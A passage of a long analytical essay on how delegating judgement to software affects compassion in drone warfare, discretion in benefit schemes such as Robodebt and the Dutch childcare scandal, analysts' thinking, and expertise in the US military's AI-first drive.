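These figures are a poor measure of compassion. Soldiers in close combat also develop the disorder because someone tried to kill them, which rarely happens to a drone operator at a base in the United States. Exhaustion can have ordinary causes too. In an Air Force survey of more than 800 drone crew members between 2009 and 2011, 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high stress, but Air & Space Forces Magazine says long, erratic schedules caused crews' stress more often than combat did. A pilot can be exhausted without caring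 about anyone on the ground, or care deeply and stay healthy. Moral injury would be a closer measure, though it also appears only after the harm.

### How a camera can bring people closer

A drone crew can be far from a target and still see the people there closely. The pilot of a fast jet may pass over a target and see only a building. A drone crew in another country may watch the same building for weeks, learn when the man inside gets up and see him play with his children. The camera stays on after the missile hits, so the crew may see who comes to collect the body. *The Distance Paradox*, an article about the crews of Britain's Reaper drones, calls this "visual intimacy" and considers how it can make targets seem human again.

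Campo's interviews complicate this explanation. Crews who had tracked a target for a long time did not react noticeably differently to the killing from crews who had not, and high-definition video made no difference either. Long surveillance may increase or reduce sympathy for a target, because a crew can watch him plant bombs as well as play with his children. It could also affect whether a crew fires more than how the crew feels afterwards. If seeing a target's family made some crews hold back, those crews would have had no killing to describe. Campo concludes that the technology lets crews both connect with the people they watch and detach from them.

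### Systems that choose the target

Evidence about drone crews applies only partly to systems like Maven or Lavender, because the crews' closeness to the people they watched came from work that this software takes over. Someone had to watch a house for weeks to learn who lived there. If software searches the video and phone records instead, an officer may receive a location and a probability, never see any children who live there, and move on to the next target before the missile lands.

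Drone crews also have a chance to hold back at the last moment. An officer who approves targets from a list still has that chance, but has less to make them hesitate. Only the people who design and deploy a fully autonomous weapon can hold back, and they can't know exactly whom it will kill. Drone crews' emotional reactions therefore don't prove that compassion will survive further delegation, but they may show what people lose when software watches the targets for them.

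Software could also make people more aware of those they might harm. Before an officer approves a strike, a screen could show recent video of the site, an estimate of how many people live there, and what happened after similar strikes. Researchers could test whether this changes decisions by showing officers in an exercise the same targets with and without this information. A good result would be fewer approvals of doubtful targets without more refusals of justified ones, because refusing a strike out of compassion for a gunman's family could leave him free to shoot other people.

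### What killers owe the people they kill

Even if compassion saved no lives, people might still owe it to those they kill. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, objected that a person facing an autonomous weapon has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". If a futile appeal matters, his objection holds whether or not the appeal would have saved the person.

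One difficulty is that nobody can appeal to an artillery shell either. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, write that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter so much whether a machine or a human kills a combatant. They ask whether the critics' concerns apply equally to long-distance weapons that people guide.

Renic and Schwarz answer that the wrong lies in how the killers choose the target, since the explosion may be identical. Before firing a shell, a person can consider what the target's life is worth and see a reason not to fire. Renic and Schwarz accept that people often fail to do this, but think an autonomous weapon cannot do it at all. This distinguishes such a weapon from a shell that someone has aimed with care, but distinguishes it less well from an officer who approves a list of targets without thinking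 about anyone on it. That officer may even be more at fault, having been able to consider those people and chosen not to.

Whatever killers owe their victims must also be weighed against the victims' interest in staying alive. A villager who had to choose would probably prefer a machine without compassion that rarely hits the wrong house to a compassionate soldier who does so more often. Someone can accept this choice and still hold that the people responsible for the machine have a duty to consider the villager when they set its rules and decide where to use it.

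Part of that duty may begin only after a death. An accurate database could have saved the children in Minab even if nobody felt anything for them. Once the children were dead, their families could reasonably expect people who understood what they had done to explain and apologise, which better software cannot do.

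## Analysis and discretion in government offices

Governments also owe explanations for smaller wrongs, such as billing a citizen for money they never owed. Such wrongs can begin in two kinds of work that civil offices give to machines. One is casework, which means deciding on a single person's benefit, permit or fine. The other is analysis, which means working out what is happening and writing it up for someone else to act on.

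### From the counter to the computer

Caseworkers depend on discretion, the authority to fit a rule to the case at hand. A benefits officer uses it to accept a form that a claimant hands in two days late because of a funeral. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials "street-level bureaucrats" and argued that their many small choices in effect make public policy.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed these choices in the Dutch systems for student grants and traffic fines. At first officials assessed each case on paper. Later they entered cases on a screen that took them through fixed questions, and eventually the computer handled most cases from start to finish. A camera photographs a speeding car, software finds the owner from the number plate, and the fine goes out without anyone asking whether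 the driver was taking somebody to hospital. The staff who remain mostly run the system, design it, or answer questions from the public.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that much of the discretion moved to the system designers. Statutes leave gaps, which designers must fill before a computer can apply the law. If a grant depends on whether a student lives with their parents, for example, a designer must decide how to count a student who goes home every weekend. A mistake in that decision affects every student in the same position, rather than the one student an official at a counter would have misjudged, and the designer may never meet any of them.

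### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme depended on a choice of this kind. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits were based on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year. The department divided the year's income evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings unless they proved otherwise.

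Averaging income over a year can make correct payments look like overpayments. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the full A$500 for the remaining 13 fortnights, as she is entitled to. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone with that fortnightly income would get only A$50, so the system calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,850.

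Before Robodebt, officials had matched the same records for years, and compliance officers picked out suspicious cases and could ask employers for payslips. These officers reviewed about 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, Robodebt started roughly that many in a week, and people had to find their own payslips from years earlier. According to the 2021 Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement with the victims, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

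In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Many people had seen that it was faulty. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected such debts, but the department kept raising them without challenging the rulings in court. That same year, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of the department that it was demanding money people did not owe.

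Taylor still had the skill to recognise a false debt, but she and her colleagues lacked the authority to stop one, and the people who had that authority were unwilling to use it. The scheme did not involve advanced AI, and a clerk could have done the averaging by hand. Automation mattered because it let the department apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people without paying anyone to look at their files.

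### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, review by officials did not protect benefit applicants from discrimination. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why they had scored highly. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used nationality as an indicator of risk, and ruled that this was discriminatory.

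The model helped to decide who came under suspicion, but the harshest part of the policy was a rule that people wrote and applied. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority could reclaim the entire benefit. For example, if childcare cost €12,000 a year, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parents could prove only €1,500 of their €2,000 share, reducing the benefit in proportion to the unproven €500 would mean repaying about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would owe €10,000.

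The authority ruined thousands of families in this way. A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts, and the government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), reached a similar conclusion in 2024.

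Officials believed that the law required full repayment, and for years the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the same law allowed a proportionate reduction. On that reading, officials had always had the power to be fair, but their superiors and the courts had told them otherwise. Some officials saw the injustice anyway. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that the agency had wronged one group of parents and ought to compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

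It is harder to judge whether officials were willing to make exceptions. Politicians had demanded a crackdown after news of organised benefit fraud in 2013, and an official who let a suspected parent off took a personal risk. Some officials may have wanted to make exceptions but been afraid to, while others probably thought the parents were cheats. Neither attitude came from the model, although a high risk score may have made it easier to believe that a parent was cheating.

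### Do civil servants follow algorithms?

Reviewers are a safeguard only if they can resist bad advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for automation bias. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction that other evidence contradicted. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but participants may still have trusted both sources too much.

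The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' apparent ethnic background. Participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype, whoever had given it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence". It can lead to unequal outcomes even when an algorithm's errors are equal. If an algorithm wrongly flags 100 families from each of two groups, and officials clear 60 in the group they like and 40 in the group they distrust, 40 innocent families remain under suspicion in the first group and 60 in the second.

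Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no selective adherence when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They ran it shortly after the childcare scandal broke, and they suggest that the publicity had made officials alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they did not test civil servants before the scandal, so officials may already have differed from the public.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just Like I Thought'*, found that 124 Dutch police officers were more inclined to trust and follow an AI's recommendation when it matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendation made no difference. Officers this selective would rarely follow a machine blindly, but would also rarely accept its corrections.

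A larger experiment from 2025 had more discouraging results. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They were not civil servants, but a tax official under orders to catch fraud might also put their employer's goals ahead of fairness.

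### When discretion is the problem

Defenders of automation can point out that officials with discretion often decide badly. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag compared asylum decisions in the United States and found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Differences between the applicants' stories can't explain a gap that large. For *What Do I Need to Vote?* (2015), White, Nathan and Faller emailed questions about voting to local election officials in 48 states. Officials were less likely to answer when the sender had a Latino name.

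A Colombian whose case went to the first judge would lose nothing worth keeping if a computer applied one rule to everybody. One rule is also easier to inspect and change than the habits of a thousand officials. When regulators examined the Dutch model, they could establish that it used nationality, whereas a prejudiced official may never write the prejudice down.

But a faulty rule harms everyone it covers, whereas officials who err in different directions leave some people unharmed. In both scandals, the rule was also much harder to change in practice than in principle. Senior Australian officials had legal advice and tribunal decisions against averaging, yet the scheme ran for more than four years. The case for automation therefore depends on the government wanting to find its own mistakes.

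An office could use software for ordinary cases and let officials depart from the result if they write down why. Auditors could check whether the exceptions went mainly to people with certain surnames or good lawyers. The Dutch parliament added a general hardship clause to the law on income-related benefits in 2020. Officials still need the confidence to apply it, and those who have spent ten years carrying out a computer's decisions may have little practice at making exceptions.

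### Writing as a way of understanding

Many people who write for a living say they don't know what they think until they have written it down. If that is true of officials, those who let software draft their papers lose a way of working out what they think.

Suppose an official is preparing a brief on closing a rural hospital. Her notes record that the next hospital is 40 minutes away and that half the patients have no car. When she starts to write that patients will go to the city instead, she has to ask herself how they would get there. Notes can list facts without connecting them, but a written argument has to connect them, and working out how sends her back to the evidence. A language model would have written a smooth sentence about improved transport links, whether or not they existed. She might still catch the problem when she read the draft, but she would have to notice a gap that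 the prose had hidden. Denzel, the Marine Corps planner, saw staffs skip the hard parts of military plans in the same way.

According to Fortune (2025), the US judge Sara Ellis criticised immigration agents for using ChatGPT to write reports on their use of force. In at least one body-camera video, an agent gave the program very little information and asked it to compile the narrative. Ellis wrote that the practice might explain why the reports were inaccurate. Such a report is supposed to record what the agent saw and why force seemed necessary, and sometimes the agent is the only source for both. A chatbot can't supply either, and an agent who had to write them out might have discovered that the reason was weak.

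One objection is that ministers have always acted on analysis that other people wrote. *AI and Expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegated sensing and sense-making, because a president can't attend another government's cabinet meetings. But a minister could question the person who wrote a paper, and someone who has only skimmed a machine's draft may not be able to answer.

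Another objection is that finished papers are a poor record of thinking. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay by people who build AI-based intelligence programmes, points out that the explanations an analyst rejected and the doubts about sources usually don't accompany the document. The essay calls for software to record all of this in a structured form, so that agencies can measure how often assessments turn out right and improve them. This would be better than a two-page summary. But somebody would still have to read the record critically, and an analyst who never weighed the alternatives may struggle to do so.

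### What the studies of office work measured

People who argue that AI reduces critical thinking at work usually cite a 2025 survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues asked 319 people who used generative AI at least weekly to describe tasks they had done with it, and collected 936 examples. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Respondents also said they spent less of their thinking on gathering material and composing, and more on checking and adapting what the AI had produced.

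The survey relied on people's accounts of their own thinking, which they judge poorly. It also can't show whether trusting the AI makes people think less. They may instead be giving it tasks that need little thought, such as wording a meeting invitation, where they have good reason to trust it and an analyst loses nothing by thinking less.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), the essay-writing study from the MIT Media Lab, had a stronger design but far fewer participants. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues divided 54 people into three groups, which wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. Each person attended three sessions over several months and wore sensors that recorded the brain's electrical activity. Connections between brain regions were weakest in the ChatGPT group. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote a sentence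 from it, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

The quotations are the more telling result, because people who can't recall their own sentences would probably struggle to defend them to a minister. Weaker brain connectivity is harder to interpret. It could mean shallower thought or just less work, as when someone copies a paragraph. Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without it and those who had worked unaided used it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than people who had written unaided throughout. The researchers call this "cognitive debt", but the former ChatGPT users had also had less practice at writing unaided, and each group had only nine people.

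Neither study checked whether anybody reached a wrong conclusion. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues did, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment with 758 management consultants. One task required them to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes, which contained a clue that reversed the obvious answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60–70% of those using GPT-4, depending on whether they had been trained to use it. Assessors rated the AI users' written recommendations more highly, even when the answer was wrong. The consultants' work is closer to a policy analyst's than a student essay is. Today's models would very likely find that clue, so the percentages are out of date, but a polished paper with a wrong conclusion is still a danger on tasks where current models fail.

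Writers inside the intelligence services have similar worries, though they offer more arguments than measurements. Deborah Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that analysts may give too much weight to machine-written assessments because they sound authoritative, and that an illusion of understanding can spread as analysts share them. In the essay *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, argues that software which rewards speed and easy reading makes deep understanding harder to sustain. If, as Edmondson adds, the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error, an agency could go for years without noticing it.

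Refusing to use the tools also has drawbacks. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, the former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier thinks agencies that don't change risk becoming obsolete before they realize it. A policymaker who doesn't get an answer in time will ask a chatbot directly, and no analyst will have checked its answer.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an error of this kind showed up quickly. A US intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called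 off the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

The analyst, who worked for US special operations command, first asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, a summary of CNN's reporting. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

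The second use may have mattered as much as the first. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. The standard format had been a rough sign that a trained person had reviewed the evidence, because producing it took work. Once software could produce it in seconds, the format was no longer much evidence of that review. Writing the report by hand would also have given the analyst another chance to ask which line of the manifest supported the claim.

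It isn't clear whether the analyst lacked skill or time. CNN's sources said that younger analysts tend to trust these tools too readily, which suggests they never developed the skill to judge them. The sources also said that AI has put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, so even a capable analyst may have had no time to check. One source said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. The difference may be small, since a former senior official quoted in Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* described the internal tools as mostly repackaged copies of commercial ones.

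American intelligence analysts made almost the same mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. Those analysts had persuaded themselves that the cargo was real, but in 2026 it seems nobody needed persuading, because one person passed on an inference that no human had made.

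People also caught the error, which shows that someone could still question a report and had the authority to halt an operation. But they caught it only once the aircraft were in the air. CNN's sources said that officials have no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce, and that similar errors have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, the CIA expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for its analysts within a few years and is already experimenting with ways to check and cite what AI contributes. In this case, printing the manifest entry next to the conclusion would have let anyone who knew the subject see whether one followed from the other. A label saying that AI helped would not have been enough, since readers may soon see one on every report.

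## Faith in technological solutions and the standing of human expertise

Institutions' choices about what to fund and reward make analysts feel pressure to write faster. These choices can lower the standing of a skill even when the people who have it are as good as ever. Critics of delegation blame this loss of standing on a belief that technology can solve problems that are really political or human.

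### Fixes, solutionism and ordinary tools

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, popularised the phrase "technological fix" in the 1960s. He meant a technology that gets round a social problem without requiring people to change their behaviour. To reduce traffic deaths, for example, a government could spend decades persuading people to drive carefully, or it could require safer cars. Weinberg liked such fixes because they often work sooner. He accepted that they leave the underlying problem in place, but thought they could give slower reforms time to work.

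The writer Evgeny Morozov popularized a harsher term, "solutionism", with his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. It means redefining a messy situation as a neat problem because software can solve neat problems. Weinberg knew that the drivers of the safer cars were still careless, whereas a solutionist would stop thinking about them.

An army that uses software to translate captured letters is just using a tool. If it lines a border with sensors because its government can't reach a settlement with the neighbours, that is a technological fix, which may be sensible. The fix becomes solutionism when officials describe the conflict itself as a shortage of sensors.

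### The panacea argument

The critics' argument runs:

1. An institution recasts a political or human problem as a technical one.
2. Money and prestige go to the people who supply the technical answer.
3. The institution cuts or ignores other kinds of expertise.
4. It can then no longer see what the technology misses, so it carries on when the policy fails.

Each of these can happen without the next. A government with a growing budget can pay for both satellites and linguists, and one with a shrinking budget may lay off linguists without buying anything to replace them.

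Schneider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* describes wargames that offer some evidence that expertise protects people from misplaced faith in technology. Players on the brink of nuclear war received a cyber weapon for attacking the enemy's nuclear command system. They were told that its effects were uncertain, but they tended to dismiss the uncertainty. Those who knew little about nuclear strategy were more likely to use the weapon and to attack nuclear arsenals. An institution that loses its specialists may therefore trust new technology more, though the specialists in these games may have differed from the other players in more than expertise.

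### Counting progress in Vietnam

The critics' standard example is the Vietnam War. It had no front line whose movement could show who was winning, so American officials looked for other measures. Their strategy was attrition, killing enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, and the body count was supposed to measure its progress.

In Vietnam, units often had to estimate the number of enemy dead, and a commander's career could depend on the count. Soldiers sometimes counted dead villagers as enemy fighters. After the war Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had commanded there. Most of those who replied said units had often inflated the count, and only 2% thought it was a valid measure of progress.

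Even an honest body count would have been a poor measure of progress in the Vietnam War. In 1967 the US command claimed about 88,000 enemy dead. By common estimates, about 200,000 young men reached military age each year in North Vietnam alone. If only half of them were fit to fight, they could have replaced everyone the command claimed to have killed. The count also did not measure how many deaths North Vietnam's leaders would accept.

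The Hamlet Evaluation System was meant to measure control of the countryside. From 1967, American advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets every month, from A to E, on 18 indicators, half for security and half for development, such as schools and clinics. The system averaged the grades and classed hamlets with a C or better as relatively secure.

Averaging a hamlet's grades could hide poor security, which mattered most. Suppose an adviser gave a hamlet a D on all nine security indicators because guerrillas collected taxes there every night, but a B on all nine development indicators because it had a new school and clinic. The hamlet would average a C and count as relatively secure.

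The grades were often doubtful. Few advisers spoke Vietnamese, and most stayed for only a year. An adviser could visit only some of the hamlets each month, and for the rest often relied on a local official who had reasons to report progress. At the end of 1967 the system rated about two-thirds of the population as living in relatively secure places. Weeks later, in the Tet offensive, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities. The attacks were mainly on towns, so they don't prove that the hamlet grades were wrong, but officials had used those grades as evidence that the war was going well.

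Edward Lansdale, an Air Force officer with long experience in the region, later recalled telling Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that his list of things to measure left out the feelings of the Vietnamese people. This fits the critics' argument well, but in his 1995 memoir McNamara attributed the government's ignorance to the anti-communist purges of the 1950s, which he said had driven out the State Department's best East Asia specialists. If so, politics had removed the experts before McNamara introduced his statistics, which may have filled a gap that already existed.

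### Analysts who contradicted the optimists

Some of the war's best-informed pessimists also worked with numbers. In 1967 the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, under the economist Alain Enthoven, studied reports of firefights and found that the enemy had started most of them. The enemy could therefore limit its losses by fighting less often, and sending more American troops would do little to speed up attrition. Enthoven used this finding to argue against the large reinforcements the commander in Vietnam wanted.

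In the same period Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, concluded from captured documents that the enemy might have about twice as many people as the military officially estimated. The military command refused to include part-time militia in the total, and the CIA's leaders eventually accepted a compromise close to the military's figure. Adams had the skill to find the error but lacked the standing to correct it, much like Colleen Taylor in the Robodebt scheme.

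The people who ran the hamlet system also tried to repair it. In a version introduced in 1970, advisers answered factual questions and a computer calculated the grades using weights the advisers did not know. This made it harder for them to aim for a particular result.

These cases suggest that the demand for good news was more to blame than measurement. An adviser who felt pressure to report progress could have written an optimistic letter as easily as an optimistic grade, and officials could ignore a discouraging number as easily as they ignored Lansdale.

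### The AI-first Pentagon

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". His memo, issued by what the administration calls the Department of War (2026), requires the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. It also creates a board that can waive rules standing in the way, except those set by law.

Under the orders, officials must measure how much people use AI systems and how these systems affect missions, then base future funding mainly on the results. Exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate AI" face a review of their funding. This directly supports the critics' claim that money goes to technical solutions. It could also discourage practice without AI, because a commander who switches off the software to maintain officers' skills may have to defend the exercise's budget.

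Use is much easier to measure than effect. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 to give the department's staff access to commercial chatbots. Hegseth told everyone in the department to use AI every day, according to The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform*. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the site and about 500,000 were using it almost daily, according to an official's speech covered in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Before the administration took office, about 80,000 people there used generative AI. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure from another official a day later. The site can't have had more users in one week than in total, so at least one figure must be out of date or count something different.

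These totals can rise without the department getting any better at its work. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email counts as a user, as does someone who has it write a report to Congress, which officials boasted of doing in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). If officials work out what they think by writing, having a chatbot write the report may be a loss, even though it raises the total.

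Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, compares the 13,000 targets that US forces hit in Iran to the sorties and bombs that officials counted in Vietnam. CNAS's *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) notes that Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones during the campaign, and that its government was still in place in June. Maven may have done everything its users asked of it, but it is doubtful whether destroying targets faster could ever have achieved what the United States wanted. Judging that requires people who understand Iran.

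Hegseth's defenders can reasonably answer that an order to use AI everywhere may be the only way to get an institution as slow as the US Army to change. Steckler recounts that the Army needed twelve years to replace its fitness test. People also can't discover what a tool is good for until they try it. But the order would work better with more people to find out where the tools fail, and these technical experts have been neglected too. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of advanced AI on its most secret networks to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that it did not expand its testing, workforce or legal capacity to match.

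### Cutting staff before the savings arrive

In August 2026 Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in *Foreign Affairs* that leaders could hollow out the armed forces if they cut staff because they expect AI to save work. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) says the essay is also about the effects on human judgement.

Part of the danger is that posts may be cut before anyone knows how much work the software can do. Suppose an office of 100 people expects software to do 40% of its work and cuts 40 posts. If the software does only 15%, the remaining 60 people have work for 85, or over 40% more each. They would probably cope by doing less checking, including of the software's output.

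One case matches this warning closely. In August 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would cut the staff of its technical library by nearly 80%, to 40 people, while bringing in AI, according to Dallas Express' *AI Spurs Job Losses* (2025). The Pentagon promised savings of $25 million a year. That is roughly $156,000 for each of the about 160 posts removed, which is close to what an employee might cost. The savings therefore seem to come from dismissing people, whether or not the AI can do their work. Officials also justified the cut by saying that the library's functions duplicated others.

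The Pentagon's wider cuts fit the warning less well. It eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, or 10% of the total, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*, though Steckler puts the loss at roughly 8%. Hegseth said the cuts were meant to move money to other military programmes and remove weak performers (Shane, 2025, *Cuts to staff, budget will boost military strength, Hegseth says*). GenAI.mil did not open until December 2025. Civilian cuts were also not new. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) reports that 22 of 40 defence organisations had planned reductions for at least one of the fiscal years 2023 to 2025.

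The way the department cut staff still put expertise at risk. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that a scheme paying people to resign was a key part of the cuts. PBS News reported early in 2025 that the department also planned not to replace about 6,000 people a month who would leave anyway. Under both methods, people choose whether to leave, and those who do may not be the ones whose work a machine can do. The civilian workforce includes intelligence staff as well as accountants and mechanics.

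Nobody knows how much harm the cuts did, because the Pentagon did not evaluate their effect on readiness or workload. It also had no plan to assess their effect on productivity, according to Defense One (2026). This is the best evidence for the claim that an institution can stop noticing what it has lost, although GAO auditors did notice.

Evidence on training is thinner. In Small Wars Journal, an Army officer describes a strong appetite for drones and AI software alongside "active divestment" from developing leaders. As an executive officer, the writer repeatedly tried to send soldiers to courses such as Ranger School, but the money never appeared or went elsewhere at the last minute. One officer's year can't establish a trend, and the account doesn't show that the money went to AI. An essay in War on the Rocks suggests why education might lose out anyway. A new weapon's longer range is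 obvious at once, while the benefit of educating an officer may take years to appear. A budget official who has to show results this year would prefer the weapon even without any special faith in technology.

### The work that automation creates

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay argues that leaders who expect machines simply to replace people misunderstand automation. Computers created an enormous amount of work, because people had to write programs, build networks, repair faults and train users. Lindsay expects military AI to do the same. Besides good data and judgement, armed forces will need people to keep adapting the software as the enemy changes tactics. As more systems depend on each other, the organisation becomes more complicated and needs more people to coordinate it.

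One of Lindsay's examples is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. In 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on it. He pointed out that military software became reliable only because people kept fixing it while it was in use. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and there were debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

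The U-2 spy plane is a happier example. In ChinaTalk's *Can AI Beat the Pentagon’s Bureaucracy?*, Garrett Berntsen, head of AI at the consultancy Accenture Federal Services, points out that the aircraft's photographs were useful to the president in the Cuban missile crisis because the government had built a new organisation to interpret them. Berntsen's company sells help with this kind of reorganisation, but the history supports his point. A better camera made skilled interpreters more important, at least until software could do part of their work.

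A recent trial at Nellis Air Force Base looks like evidence against Lindsay, but the AI system still depended on people. According to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, the system took less than a minute to produce plans, 97% of which were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The AI system's time does not include the supplier's earlier work to clean up the spreadsheets and put the written material into a form the software could use, and experienced planners still had to finish the plans. The essay therefore cautiously recommends shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keeping the people who coordinate it and answer for it, because a staff with no spare experts may fail under attack.

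Lindsay's argument may weaken as AI becomes able to prepare its own data and repair its own code. The extra work may also not go to the people whose standing the critics want to protect. For example, a headquarters could hire fifty data engineers and still have nobody who has lived in Iran.

Lindsay also argues that human work is overlooked because contractors and military services have political and financial incentives to exaggerate what AI can do and play down the people it depends on. Parnas complained that some people admitted the missile-defence software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its suppliers said that a laser-guided bomb could destroy a target with a single hit. Congress's auditors found that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided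 munitions, according to The Nation (2026). If exaggeration comes from self-interest, independent tests of the claims will do more good than warning officials against solutionism.

### Slower than the rhetoric

The Pentagon has changed much less than its leaders' language suggests. Canter (2026) writes in *Automating the Action Officer* that its staff officers still do essentially the same work as in 1956 or 1996. Steckler finds that military AI consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data. The Replicator programme was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered hundreds of drones. The AI-first strategy set a deadline of July 2026 for demonstrating its main projects. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed this deadline, although *The Machine Staff* reports that one of the projects, an AI system that gives commanders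 options, launched in June. The department's chief AI officer worries that the department does not have enough computing power.

Because adoption has been slow, AI is unlikely to have pushed much human expertise out of the armed forces already. The slow pace also makes Probasco's warning more urgent, because the civilians left in 2025 and much of the technology that might do their work has yet to arrive.

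Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, also says the Army would not admit that a machine had failed. From 2014 it paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. This didn't make units more effective, and some left their Shadows behind when they deployed. But the Army rewarded people who persevered and reported success, and junior leaders had few ways to raise concerns. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing the end of the programme, the Army was still publishing papers that praised it.

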